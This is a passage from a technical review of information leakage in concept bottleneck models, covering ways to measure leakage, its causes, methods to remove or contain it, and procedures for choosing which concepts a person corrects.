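The true concept narrows the possible species from four to two, so it carries 1 bit about the label. The predicted value is different for each species, so it carries 2 bits, and the extra bit is leakage. Rounding the predicted value always gives the correct concept, and a label predictor that has learned the four values also gets every species right.

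Now a person confirms that a raven has black wings, and the model changes 0.7 to 1. The new value no longer separates ravens from crows. If the label predictor receives only ones and zeros, its best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

A second concept, "large", shows leakage between concepts. It is true for ravens and swans, so the true value of "black wings" gives no information about whether a bird in this example is large. But the predicted value identifies the species, so it leaks 1 bit about "large".

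This definition can miss a predicted value that no longer represents its concept. If the model gave 0.9 to crows and swans and 0.1 to ravens and doves, the value would still carry 1 bit about the label, the same as the true concept, but it would be unrelated to black wings. Concept accuracy would reveal the problem because it would be only 50%, so a builder needs both measurements.

### Checks on a trained model

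The example suggests a test that needs no concept labels and no retraining. The builder rounds the model's concept predictions and checks whether label accuracy falls. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, ran this test on computer-drawn robots of two types. With concept labels from CLIP, a label-free CBM lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy on the robots whose concepts they overwrote with rounded predictions. When they used the true values instead, accuracy fell by 14.7 points. Most of the loss therefore came from discarding the original scores, not from the particular values that replaced them.

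Accuracy can fall after rounding for reasons other than leakage. The rounded values may lie outside the range of values used to train the label predictor. A builder can check this by retraining the label predictor on rounded values. If accuracy recovers, the rounded values still contained the information needed to predict the label. A value such as 0.55 may also reflect real uncertainty about the concept, which rounding removes.

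Another quick test, used by Mahinpei and colleagues in 2021, is to predict the label from concepts unrelated to it. In a model that grades arthritis, such a concept might be "this is a left knee". The builder fits a simple classifier that predicts the grade from this concept alone, first with the true values and then with the predicted ones. If the classifier does no better than guessing with the true values but does better with the predicted ones, the concept leaks. Wang and Paschke's CIFAR-10 model with random dictionary phrases is an extreme case of the same effect.

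Rounding concept values to 0 or 1 doesn't always remove leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage in hard (rounded) concepts, though less of it. Rounded values can leak information through their errors. For instance, if the model mislabels left knees mainly when the arthritis is severe, a wrong label is evidence of a high grade.

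Saliency maps can show which parts of an image a model uses to predict a concept. Margeloiu and colleagues used three methods to draw these maps for bird concepts that their models had predicted correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg.

The same happened in independently trained models, whose concept encoders are never trained on the label loss. A likely reason is that CUB's concept labels are set per species, so an encoder that recognises a species from its head can predict the leg colour without using the legs.

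Margeloiu and colleagues warn that current saliency methods may not suit concepts. Even a map that covers only the wing wouldn't rule out leakage, because the wing's pixels can also reveal the species. Saliency maps are better for choosing which concepts to test more closely.

Margeloiu and colleagues also applied one of these methods to the label predictors, to see which concepts mattered for each species. They compared the results with those from a predictor given the true concepts. The agreement ($R^2$) was 0.47 for the sequentially trained model and 0.24 for the jointly trained one.

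### Comparing true and predicted concepts

If the test set has concept labels, a builder can train two classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concepts and one from the predicted ones. Debole and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. They order the concepts by how strongly the true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train two linear classifiers on the first $\ell$ concepts and subtract their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1:

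$$\text{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{predicted}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{k\,Z}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the highest possible score 1. If the true values of three concepts give F1 scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, and the predicted values give 0.80, 0.85 and 0.88, the gaps are 0.30, 0.25 and −0.02. The negative gap counts as zero, so the gaps sum to 0.55. Since $kZ$ is 3 − 2 = 1, the score is also 0.55. All of it comes from the two weakest concepts, whose predicted values are better predictors of the label than they should be.

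Because negative gaps count as zero, random variation can only raise the score. A builder should therefore also score a hard CBM, to see how much of the model's score is noise. The classifiers should be at least as flexible as the model's label predictor, because a linear classifier can miss information that a neural network would use.

Margeloiu and colleagues made a similar comparison with single-concept models. They trained a separate x-ray model for each of the ten OAI concepts and compared its error with that of a predictor given the true value of the same concept. The errors are in grades, on the scale from 0 to 3.

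| Concept values from | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True labels | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained model did nearly as well with any single concept as with all ten, so a single concept's value contained most of the information about the grade. For one of the concepts, the error was 0.44 with the joint model's value and 0.80 with the true value.

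Margeloiu and colleagues describe the other two training methods as similar to the true labels. But the sequential model's error was lower than the true label's for nine of the ten concepts and equal for the tenth, so it probably leaks a little too. The leak may arise because a continuous prediction can show that a finding is borderline, while the label is a whole number.

Makonnen and colleagues measure the gap in information instead of F1. They ask how much the predicted concepts add once all the true concepts are known:

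$$I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}, C)$$

The two terms are estimated by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together. Each entropy is estimated as the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, so the classifiers' probabilities have to be well calibrated.

On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate generally fell as leakage decreased, and gradient-boosted trees were the most reliable classifiers. Some estimates on the smallest datasets were negative. True mutual information can't be negative, so a builder who gets a negative estimate needs more data or a better classifier.

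This measure misses leakage that repeats what another true concept already reveals. If the bird example includes both "black wings" and "large" as concepts, their true values identify the species. The measure is then zero, even though the predicted value for "black wings" still leaks the size. The same problem occurs with the full CUB concept set. Its per-species values determine the species, so $H(Y \mid C)$ is zero and every model gets a perfect result. The measure is more useful for incomplete concept sets.

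### Retraining with shuffled concepts

A more demanding test is to destroy the meaning of the concepts and see whether the model still predicts the right classes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so each image keeps its correct class but gets the concept labels of a random image. The concepts are as common as before and occur in the same combinations, but they are unrelated to the image and its class. A model that relies only on what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing.

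On CIFAR-100, where random guessing gives 1% accuracy, a hard CBM and the paper's own model both scored 1.0%. A stochastic CBM, which models correlations between concepts, reached 5.0%. The label-free CBM reached 65.3%, about the same as the 64.8% it reached with the correct concept labels. Its 892 continuous scores can preserve the image's information regardless of the concept names attached to them, as the scores for random dictionary phrases did.

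The paper also runs a check that needs no retraining, setting every concept to its label and recomputing the accuracy. The hard CBM's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.1%, while the label-free CBM's dropped sharply.

Shuffling measures how much a design can leak when its concepts are useless. The same design may leak less when the concepts help, because leakage then improves its predictions less. The test is therefore more useful for choosing between designs than for assessing a finished model, and it requires a full training run.

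### Scores for individual concepts

Parisini and colleagues developed two scores that follow the definition of leakage closely. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i;y) - I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares pairs of concepts. It first scales the information that two values $a$ and $b$ share by their entropies:

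$$S(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

The score is the amount by which $S$ is higher for the two predicted concepts than for the two true ones, or zero if it isn't higher:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; S(\hat{c}_i,\hat{c}_j) - S(c_i,c_j)\big)$$

CTL and ICL both run from 0 to 1, and averaging them over concepts or pairs gives a score for the whole model. In the bird example, "black wings" has a CTL of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If the model predicts "large" as exactly 0 or 1, the ICL for the pair is $1/\sqrt{2 \times 1} - 0$, or about 0.71. For real models, the researchers estimate the information from the distances between neighbouring data points.

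ICL compares two predicted concepts, while the definition above compares a predicted concept with a true one. As a result, an error shared by two predictions can raise ICL. For example, if the predicted values for "spotted wings" and "long beak" both rise in bright photographs, ICL rises too, even though neither value helps predict whether the other concept is present.

To validate the scores, Parisini and colleagues trained many CBMs and simulated correcting all of each model's concepts. They compared each model's accuracy with that of a label predictor trained on true concepts, and used the shortfall as a sign of leakage. Across eight versions of their datasets, the shortfall correlated with CTL at 0.49 to 0.84 and with ICL at 0.41 to 0.86. The weakest results came from photographs of skin lesions, where CTL explained only about a quarter of the variation between models.

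An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, did worse on most of the datasets. It was also clearly above zero for independently trained hard CBMs, which have no leakage because their label predictors learn only from true concepts.

However, the shortfall can miss leakage. In the bird example, the leaking model and a predictor trained on the true concept both get 50% after correction, so the shortfall is zero even though the concept leaks a full bit. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that a good response to corrections doesn't rule out leakage.

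### Where the leakage comes from

Parisini and colleagues used the scores to identify four causes of leakage. The first is a low concept weight $\lambda$, as in the 3D shapes example. Raising $\lambda$ reduces leakage, but only to a minimum above zero. Weights of 10 or more can also make training fail. On one artificial dataset, only three of five runs with such weights exceeded 90% label accuracy.

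Another cause of leakage is a representation that can hold more information than the concept needs. For yes-or-no concepts, models that used unbounded scores leaked more than models that used probabilities, and raising $\lambda$ reduced their leakage less.

Incomplete concept sets also cause leakage. When the researchers removed 8 of the 18 skin-lesion concepts, the accuracy of a predictor given the true concept values fell from 99.9% to 84.0%. In 14 of 15 comparisons, models with incomplete sets leaked more than models with complete ones.

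The last cause of leakage is a label predictor that is too simple. If the label depends on combinations of concepts, a linear predictor can't represent the rule, so the encoder builds part of the rule into the concept values. Using too simple a predictor increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. This may explain a 2020 result that puzzled Koh and colleagues, whose x-ray model gained less from corrections after they gave it a linear label predictor.

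A builder can tell the last two causes apart before training the full model by fitting label predictors of increasing flexibility to the true concepts. If a linear predictor does badly and a neural network does well, the cause is an inflexible label predictor. If they all do badly, the concept set is probably incomplete.

### Low scores that mislead

Skirzyński and colleagues computed both scores for four model designs on their robot images. The models had 12 concepts, which covered only six of the ten foot shapes in the test images. The probabilistic CBM represents each concept as a distribution over vectors. The energy-based CBM learns how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together. Each model's scores come from a single training run.

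| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Skirzyński and colleagues explain that, until someone makes a correction, the energy-based model predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Hiding information in the concept values wouldn't improve that prediction, so the model appears almost free of leakage even though its concepts don't explain the prediction.

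The first correction makes this model switch to predicting from its concepts. In a separate test with concept labels from CLIP, correcting at most one concept per robot lowered the model's accuracy from 83.8% to 66.2%.

The CTL and ICL scores are therefore meaningful only for the values that the label predictor receives, which in a CEM are vectors. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept supervision lowered both scores for a CEM's probabilities, while its vectors held more information about other concepts. They couldn't apply CTL and ICL to the vectors directly, because estimates of mutual information aren't comparable between vectors and single numbers, so they compared the information in the vectors of different CEMs instead.

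On two of five datasets, they also found that the vector for a concept's true state contained more information about the label than the vector for its false state. A correct intervention always selects the more informative vector, which may be one reason CEMs do well in simulated interventions.

Even when a builder measures the right values, an average across concepts can hide a serious leak in one of them. If one of 112 concepts has a CTL of 0.5 and the rest have a CTL of 0, the model's average CTL is about 0.004. Anyone who plans to let people correct a concept should check that concept's own score.

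Both scores can also miss information that several concepts carry together. Suppose two concepts are present in every image, and the model gives each a value of 0.8 or 0.9. The values match for one class and differ for the other, so together they determine the class. But in both classes, each value is 0.8 half the time and 0.9 half the time. Neither value alone helps predict the class or the other value, so CTL and ICL are zero. A linear classifier would also miss this pattern, but a tree-based one could find it.

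The concept labels also affect the result. With CUB's per-species labels, a model that infers a bird's leg colour from its head isn't leaking by this measure. Per-photograph labels would give a stricter baseline.

A low score is therefore good evidence only that each concept, taken alone, adds little information beyond its label. To find out whether the prediction depends on the concepts at all, a builder has to change their values and see whether the prediction changes.

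## Removing leakage or making it harmless

A builder who finds leakage can remove the extra information, or keep it and train the model so that corrections still work. Removal lets a person trace a prediction back to the named concepts, but it lowers accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. The experiments below simulate every correction from dataset labels.

### Hard concepts and autoregressive prediction

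A hard CBM limits leakage by giving the label predictor only zeros and ones. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez trained the encoder and the label predictor separately, so that the label predictor learned only from true concepts. To classify an image, their model draws 200 sets of concept values from the predicted probabilities and averages the label predictor's answers. If "black wings" has a probability of 0.9, its value is 1 in about 180 of the draws. The average still depends on the 0.9, but the label predictor never saw the predicted probabilities in training, so it could not learn to use extra information encoded in them.

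The draws treat the concepts as independent, which produces impossible combinations. If "fur" and "scales" each have a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the draws contain both. An autoregressive CBM avoids this by predicting the concepts one after another, each from the image and the concepts before it:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

The model might first draw "fur" with a probability of 0.5, then give "scales" a probability of 0.02 if it drew "fur" and 0.98 if it didn't.

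When a person corrects a concept that comes late in the order, the model also has to revise the earlier ones, which it does by weighting the draws. If someone marks "scales" as present, each draw with fur gets a weight of 0.02 and each draw without fur a weight of 0.98, so the probability of fur falls from 50% to 2%. Modelling such dependencies doesn't necessarily introduce new leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tested its own model, which also links concepts to each other, and found no sign of it.

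The table shows Havasi and colleagues' results on birds with all 112 concepts. The first column counts a photograph only if the model gets every concept right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the joint model identified 82.1% of the birds but got all the concepts right in only 0.1% of photographs. Its accuracy fell quickly as simulated corrections replaced its concept values, while the hard models became more accurate.

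The comparison gave the hard models an advantage because they had a two-layer label predictor and trained for 150 to 200 epochs (passes through the training data), while the soft models had a linear predictor and trained for 60. In a later comparison with 100 epochs of training for each of these designs, the autoregressive model reached 76.1%, the joint soft model 70.8% and the independently trained hard model 64.4%. So autoregressive prediction still has an advantage, but longer training probably explains much of the plain hard model's earlier good result.

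Part of the rise in concept accuracy from 68.0% to 81.4% probably comes from how CUB is labelled. Its concept labels are set per species, so once a few concepts have narrowed down the species, an autoregressive model can fill in the rest without detecting them in the image.

### A side channel that can be switched off

Hard concepts can't supply information that the concept set lacks. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a side channel of unnamed binary values $z$, with 100 values for the bird data. Training maximises

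$$\log p(c \mid x) + \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[p(y \mid c, z)\big]$$

where $c$ holds the true concepts. With only some of the concept groups available, this model matched the accuracy of a jointly trained soft CBM.

A builder can also switch the side channel off. A small extra network then estimates $z$ from the concepts alone, and accuracy drops to that of a model without a side channel. Comparing the two modes gives a completeness score, the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain:

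$$\frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

In the earlier example with crows, ravens, swans and doves, "black wings" provides 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the species, so the score is 0.5.

On the bird data, the score reached 1 before accuracy with the true concepts stopped rising. Havasi and colleagues explain that a label can give a belly colour that the photograph doesn't show. Such a concept improves the results of simulated corrections, but a model couldn't have read it from the image.

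Corrections still worked with the side channel on. On hospital records, where the task is to predict a warning score from concepts such as "severe fever", they worked as well as in a model trained with every concept, and on birds they worked nearly as well. The hybrid that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built in the same year barely responded to corrections. A likely reason for the difference is that Havasi's label predictor always received true concepts during training, so it learned to use them alongside the side channel.

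### Penalising the extra information

A builder who wants to keep continuous concept values can add a penalty on leakage to the training loss. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* does this in its Minimal CBM, where each concept's score $z_j$ should depend on the image only through the concept's true value $c_j$. The loss is

$$L_Y + \beta L_C + \gamma \sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)$$

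The last term measures how far the score's distribution for this image is from a target distribution that depends only on the concept's true value. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is centred on 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty is half the squared distance between their centres.

Suppose the model gives "black wings" a score of 3.6 for crows and 2.4 for ravens. Each score is 0.6 from the target of 3, so each adds a penalty of 0.18. Training pulls both scores towards 3, which removes the difference that distinguished the species. The random noise in the scores hides any small difference that remains. A correction sets the score to 3 or −3, so it needs no percentile rule.

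To test the penalty, the paper withheld some properties of each image, such as the colours of the floor and walls in Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-drawn objects. It then measured how much the concept values revealed about these properties beyond what the true concepts reveal, as a share of the total uncertainty about them.

| Dataset | Withheld information: CBM | Weak penalty | Strong penalty | Label accuracy: CBM | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
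|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

The penalty removes almost all the leakage on the drawn objects, but very little on CIFAR-10. Concept accuracy hardly changed on any dataset, so the lost label accuracy came mainly from the loss of other information.

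On Shapes3D, the model trained with the weak penalty still leaks, despite its low measured leakage and perfect accuracy. The autoregressive model in the same test reached only 29.7%, which is roughly what the concepts can support, so a model that gets every label right must be leaking the label itself, the object's shape. The leakage measure doesn't detect this because it covers only the colours. A builder tuning $\gamma$ should therefore also compare the model's accuracy with that of a predictor trained on true concepts, and treat any excess as leakage.

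In simulated corrections on CIFAR-10 and birds, the Minimal CBM did best with a weak or medium penalty. Ordinary CBMs sometimes made more errors after many corrections. On AwA2, where every model leaked little, the penalty made almost no difference.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise all the information that the predicted concepts $\hat{C}$ hold about the image. Leaving out a constant, one of their two versions minimises

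$$L_Y + L_C + \beta\, I(X; \hat{C})$$

A concept value has to contain some information about the image, so this penalty partly works against the concept loss. The Minimal CBM penalizes only the information beyond what the concept requires.

On birds, label accuracy rose in every design tested, for example from 70.8% to 72.6% in a jointly trained soft CBM. That model's accuracy, averaged over simulated corrections of different numbers of concept groups, rose from 54.4% to 64.6%. The gains were less consistent on other datasets than the abstract suggests. On AwA2, half of the changes in label accuracy were negative.

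Leakage also fell, with the soft CBM's Oracle Impurity Score dropping from 4.7 to 2.0, although models that don't leak can also score above zero. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the more predictive half of the concepts, the score rose to 13.2 even with the penalty, so an incomplete concept set affected the score far more than the penalty did.

It is also unclear why the method works. The penalty should reduce how much information the concepts contain about the image, but the plain CBMs' concepts contained less of it than the penalised models' did. Tests of six values of $\beta$ were inconclusive. The penalised models also use a probabilistic encoder, which only some of the plain CBMs have, and this may explain some of the gains. A fair control would use the same encoder with $\beta$ set to zero.

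### Does a hierarchy remove leakage?

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, say that a two-level concept set helps to remove leakage. For each class, GPT-4 lists five visible parts, such as a beak, and six descriptions of each part, such as "pointed". A fixed matrix $M$ of zeros and ones records which of these concepts belong to which class. Their model, SupCBM, has no trained label predictor. It scores class $j$ by adding up the values of the concepts on that class's list:

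$$\text{score}_j = \sum_i \hat{c}_i\, M_{ij}$$

Despite the paper's title, the $\hat{c}_i$ in this sum are probabilities, not hard values.

Sun and colleagues argue that the matrix prevents leakage because a concept shared by two classes adds the same amount to both scores. Only concepts that belong to just one of the two classes can separate them. This is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that a concept's value reflects its name.

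Suppose that "wedge-shaped tail" is only on the raven's list. In training, an image can get a positive label only for concepts on its own class's list, so this concept is marked as present only in photographs of ravens. The encoder can then predict it by recognising a raven's head, which also lowers the label loss. The concept would then detect ravens rather than wedge-shaped tails, and someone who corrects its value for another bird with such a tail would push the model towards "raven".

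The SupCBM paper tested for leakage by removing the most important concepts and measuring how fast accuracy fell, assuming that it should fall faster in a model with less leakage. SupCBM's accuracy fell fastest on both datasets. But a model that encoded the whole class in a few concept values would also lose accuracy quickly without them, so this test can't rule out leakage. SupCBM reached 86.0% accuracy on birds, close to the 86.4% of a classifier that uses the image features directly, but a leaking model could score as high.

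The experiment also doesn't test the effect of the hierarchy, because all its CBMs used the same two-level concept set. Sun and colleagues varied the matrix instead. When they replaced it with a trained layer, accuracy fell more slowly, so any benefit they measured comes at least partly from restricting which concepts each class can use.

The clothing experiment by Kalampalikis and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because restricting each class to its own concepts removed leakage that remained with parent-child links. A hierarchy may still be useful to the people who read it, but it isn't a reliable way to stop leakage.

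### What an incomplete concept set costs

Without leakage, a model's accuracy is limited by its named concepts. Marcou and colleagues measured this effect on AwA2 by reducing its 85 concepts to 9. A hard CBM's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 68.2%, while that of a CEM, which can leak, fell only from 92.6% to 91.9%. Better concept predictions wouldn't close the gap, because a linear classifier given the true values of the nine concepts reached only 76.2%.

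The hard CBM's accuracy fell to 47.9% with 22 bird concepts, but most of its errors came from wrong concept predictions, and corrections could fix many of them. A linear classifier given the true concept values reached 84.9%, well above the ordinary network's 64.8%. The AwA2 result is therefore better evidence that a model without leakage loses accuracy it can't regain.

In a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that builders should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The paper calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must consist of a part $\bar{C}_i$ that a correction changes and a residual part $R_i$ that the correction leaves unchanged. $R$ stands for all the residual parts together.

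The first condition, sufficiency, requires the residual parts to contain everything the image reveals about the label that the true concepts don't:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

The second, localisation, requires the label information that belongs to a concept to be in the part that a correction changes:

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Here $C_{-i}$ means all the true concepts except $i$, and $\hat{C}_{-i}$ means the model's representations of them.

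Both conditions matter in the four-bird example, where the only named concept, "black wings", leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. If the residual part contains the bird's size, it supplies that bit, so the model can identify every species and the leakage is sufficient. The wing value still provides the other bit, so the concept is localised.

Now suppose the residual part contains the species itself. The leakage is still sufficient, but the wing value adds no information, and a label predictor that relies on the residual part won't change its prediction when someone corrects that value.

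### Training with all concepts corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that sets every concept to its true value and then measures the error on the label:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

The notation $g(x \mid C := c)$ means the encoder's output after all these corrections. The builder adds this loss, multiplied by a weight $\lambda_{\text{int}}$, to the usual label and concept losses. Each training step needs one more pass through the label predictor, which slowed a CEM's training by about 10%.

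The link to sufficiency follows from the lowest value this loss can reach. With the concepts fixed at their true values, a sufficiently flexible label predictor can reduce the average loss to

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss further only by putting more useful information into the residual part. In the bird example, the minimum loss is 1 bit when the residual part is empty and zero when it contains the size.

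But the minimum loss is also zero when the residual part fully encodes the species, so the loss doesn't guarantee localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation anyway, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the true concept values that the training step already provides is simpler than storing a second copy.

In one experiment that supports this idea, an ordinary network became responsive to corrections after training with $L_{\text{int}}$, in which true concept values replaced the outputs of 22 neurons. These neurons predicted their concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 0.81, although no loss trained them to do so.

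The main test compared a hybrid model that used 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed values with an independently trained CBM that used the same concepts.

| Measure | Hybrid with $L_{\text{int}}$ | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species right, no corrections | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average ROC-AUC for concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| Top 5 weights shared with the independent CBM | 4.31 | 4.45 (second training run) |

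The hybrid also responded well to simulated corrections. After several, it was more accurate than the independent CBM with all its concepts corrected. A large hybrid trained without $L_{\text{int}}$ hardly responded to corrections and shared only 2.01 of its top five weights with the independent CBM. The architecture was the same, so the benefit comes from the training.

The method works only if a correction leaves the leaked information in place. This is true of hybrids and CEMs, but in a standard CBM the correction replaces the concept's single number and erases any other information it contained. On AwA2 with nine concepts, $L_{\text{int}}$ made a jointly trained soft CBM more accurate than an independent one, but the joint model's accuracy then fell as concepts were corrected.

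Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that benign leakage does not guarantee that a correction will help, even with suitable representations.

### Whether a user can still follow the reasoning

Critics of leakage object that a user can no longer work out the prediction from the concepts. The test on birds supports this objection. The hybrid's accuracy is 25.7 points higher than the independent CBM's, so at least a quarter of all the photographs must be ones that the hybrid gets right and the independent CBM gets wrong. For those photographs, the hybrid's answer probably depended on information outside the named concepts, which the user can't see.

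Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete concept set can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. This reply conflates two kinds of explanation. An incomplete concept set can't explain why a bird is a raven, but it can fully explain why a leak-free model predicted "raven", because that prediction depends only on the concept values. Someone with those values and the weights could calculate the prediction by hand, even if the prediction is wrong, but they couldn't do this for a leaking model.

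The hybrid gives most weight to nearly the same concepts as the independent CBM, but this doesn't resolve the objection either, because the weights alone don't show how much those concepts contribute to a prediction. For example, five concepts with values of at most 1 and weights of 2 add at most 10 to a score, while 500 unnamed values that average 1 and have weights of 0.1 add 50. The unnamed values also have no fixed range, so a small weight doesn't imply a small effect.

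The stronger, practical reply is that a partial explanation from a model that is right 73% of the time may be more useful than a complete one from a model that is right 48% of the time, especially if the user can still correct it. This makes sense for someone who mainly wants a good answer and a way to improve it, but less sense for an auditor who has to confirm that a decision used only permitted information, since the unnamed values could contain anything. The auditor needs hard concepts and has to accept the lower accuracy or pay for more concept labels.

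Leakage can also make corrections less reliable when new images differ from the training data, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern but sets it aside as a general problem of neural networks. Anyone building a model still has to deal with it, so the test set should include images from the new source.

For uses between these extremes, a builder can show the prediction with and without the side channel, as Havasi and colleagues' design allows. If the two predictions agree, the concepts are enough to reach the answer. Otherwise, the answer depends on something the concepts don't show, and the user can check the image more carefully. The builder can use the Sidechannel Independence Score from *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* to estimate in advance how often the two predictions would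 differ.

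## Deciding which concepts to correct and passing the correction on

Even a model that responds well to corrections needs a procedure for making them, because few people would check 112 concepts on every photograph. The builder must decide who supplies the new value, whether people correct concepts one at a time or in groups, what number replaces the prediction, which concept to correct first and when to stop. A correction can also update other concepts, which saves work but can spread mistakes. The results below come from simulated interventions, except for one user study and one set of recorded human answers.

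### Who supplies the value

Outside a simulation, people have to notice an error before they can correct it. In the user study *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the odds that a participant corrected at least one concept were about five times as high when the model had detected the concepts wrongly.

The benefit also depends on how accurate the corrections are. Skirzyński and colleagues allowed at most one correction per robot image. A standard CBM's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 95.2% with perfect corrections, to 89.8% with corrections from a fallible expert, and to only 84.7% with corrections from a language model. Allowing the expert up to three corrections gave 89.0%, no better than allowing one.

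Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) report in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* that interventions are also less effective when the concept labels in the training data are even moderately noisy.

### Singly, in groups or across a batch

In experiments on bird images, researchers usually correct whole groups of concepts, as Galliamov and colleagues still did in 2026. Shin, Jo and colleagues compared this with correcting single concepts in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. When they corrected the most uncertain concepts first, they had to correct 12 single concepts or 7 of the 28 groups to halve the error on birds.

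Seven groups contain about 28 concepts, so grouping wastes effort if a person has to judge each value separately. But naming a wing colour settles every value in its group, so seven groups of this kind need only seven answers, which is fewer than twelve. Builders should therefore group values that exclude each other and leave other concepts ungrouped.

A fixed number of corrections per image is also wasteful when several images are waiting. A hospital with 100 scans and time for 500 corrections could make most of them on the uncertain scans instead of five on each. On bird images, Shin and colleagues found that dividing corrections this way worked at least as well as a fixed number per image under every selection rule they tried.

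### What value to set

To correct a concept in a model that uses probabilities, a person only has to enter a 1 or a 0, but they can't always tell which is right. When part of a bird is out of sight, some experiments set the concepts for that part to 0. When Shin and colleagues tested this on photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, the error rose to more than seven times its starting level. A bird whose wings are out of sight may still have black wings, so an interface needs a "can't tell" answer that leaves the prediction unchanged.

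In models that represent concepts as vectors, a correction works only if a concept's "present" and "absent" vectors differ. Skirzyński and colleagues found that in the probabilistic CBM, these vectors hardly differed for two of the three concepts that determined the label. The concept detector did no better than chance on those two, so training had hardly separated their vectors, and a correction barely changed the label predictor's input. Measuring the distance between each concept's two vectors would reveal this problem before anyone uses the model.

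When concepts have no fixed score that means "present", *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds an offset to the score of every concept labelled as present, then rescales the result. On ImageNet, an offset of 0.5 raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%. It fixed 41% of the wrong predictions and changed 2.7% of the right ones. This simulation used labels for all the concepts at once, so it doesn't show what a few corrections would achieve.

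### Which concept comes first

Shin and colleagues gave each concept a score $s_i$ and corrected the highest-scoring concepts first. Apart from random order, their main rules were:

- **Uncertainty:** $s_i = H(\hat{c}_i)$, the entropy of the predicted concept. It is highest at a probability of 0.5.
- **Weight in the label:** $s_i = \sum_j \left| \hat{c}_i\, \partial f_j / \partial \hat{c}_i \right|$, where $f_j$ is the score for class $j$. With a linear label predictor, the derivative is just the weight.
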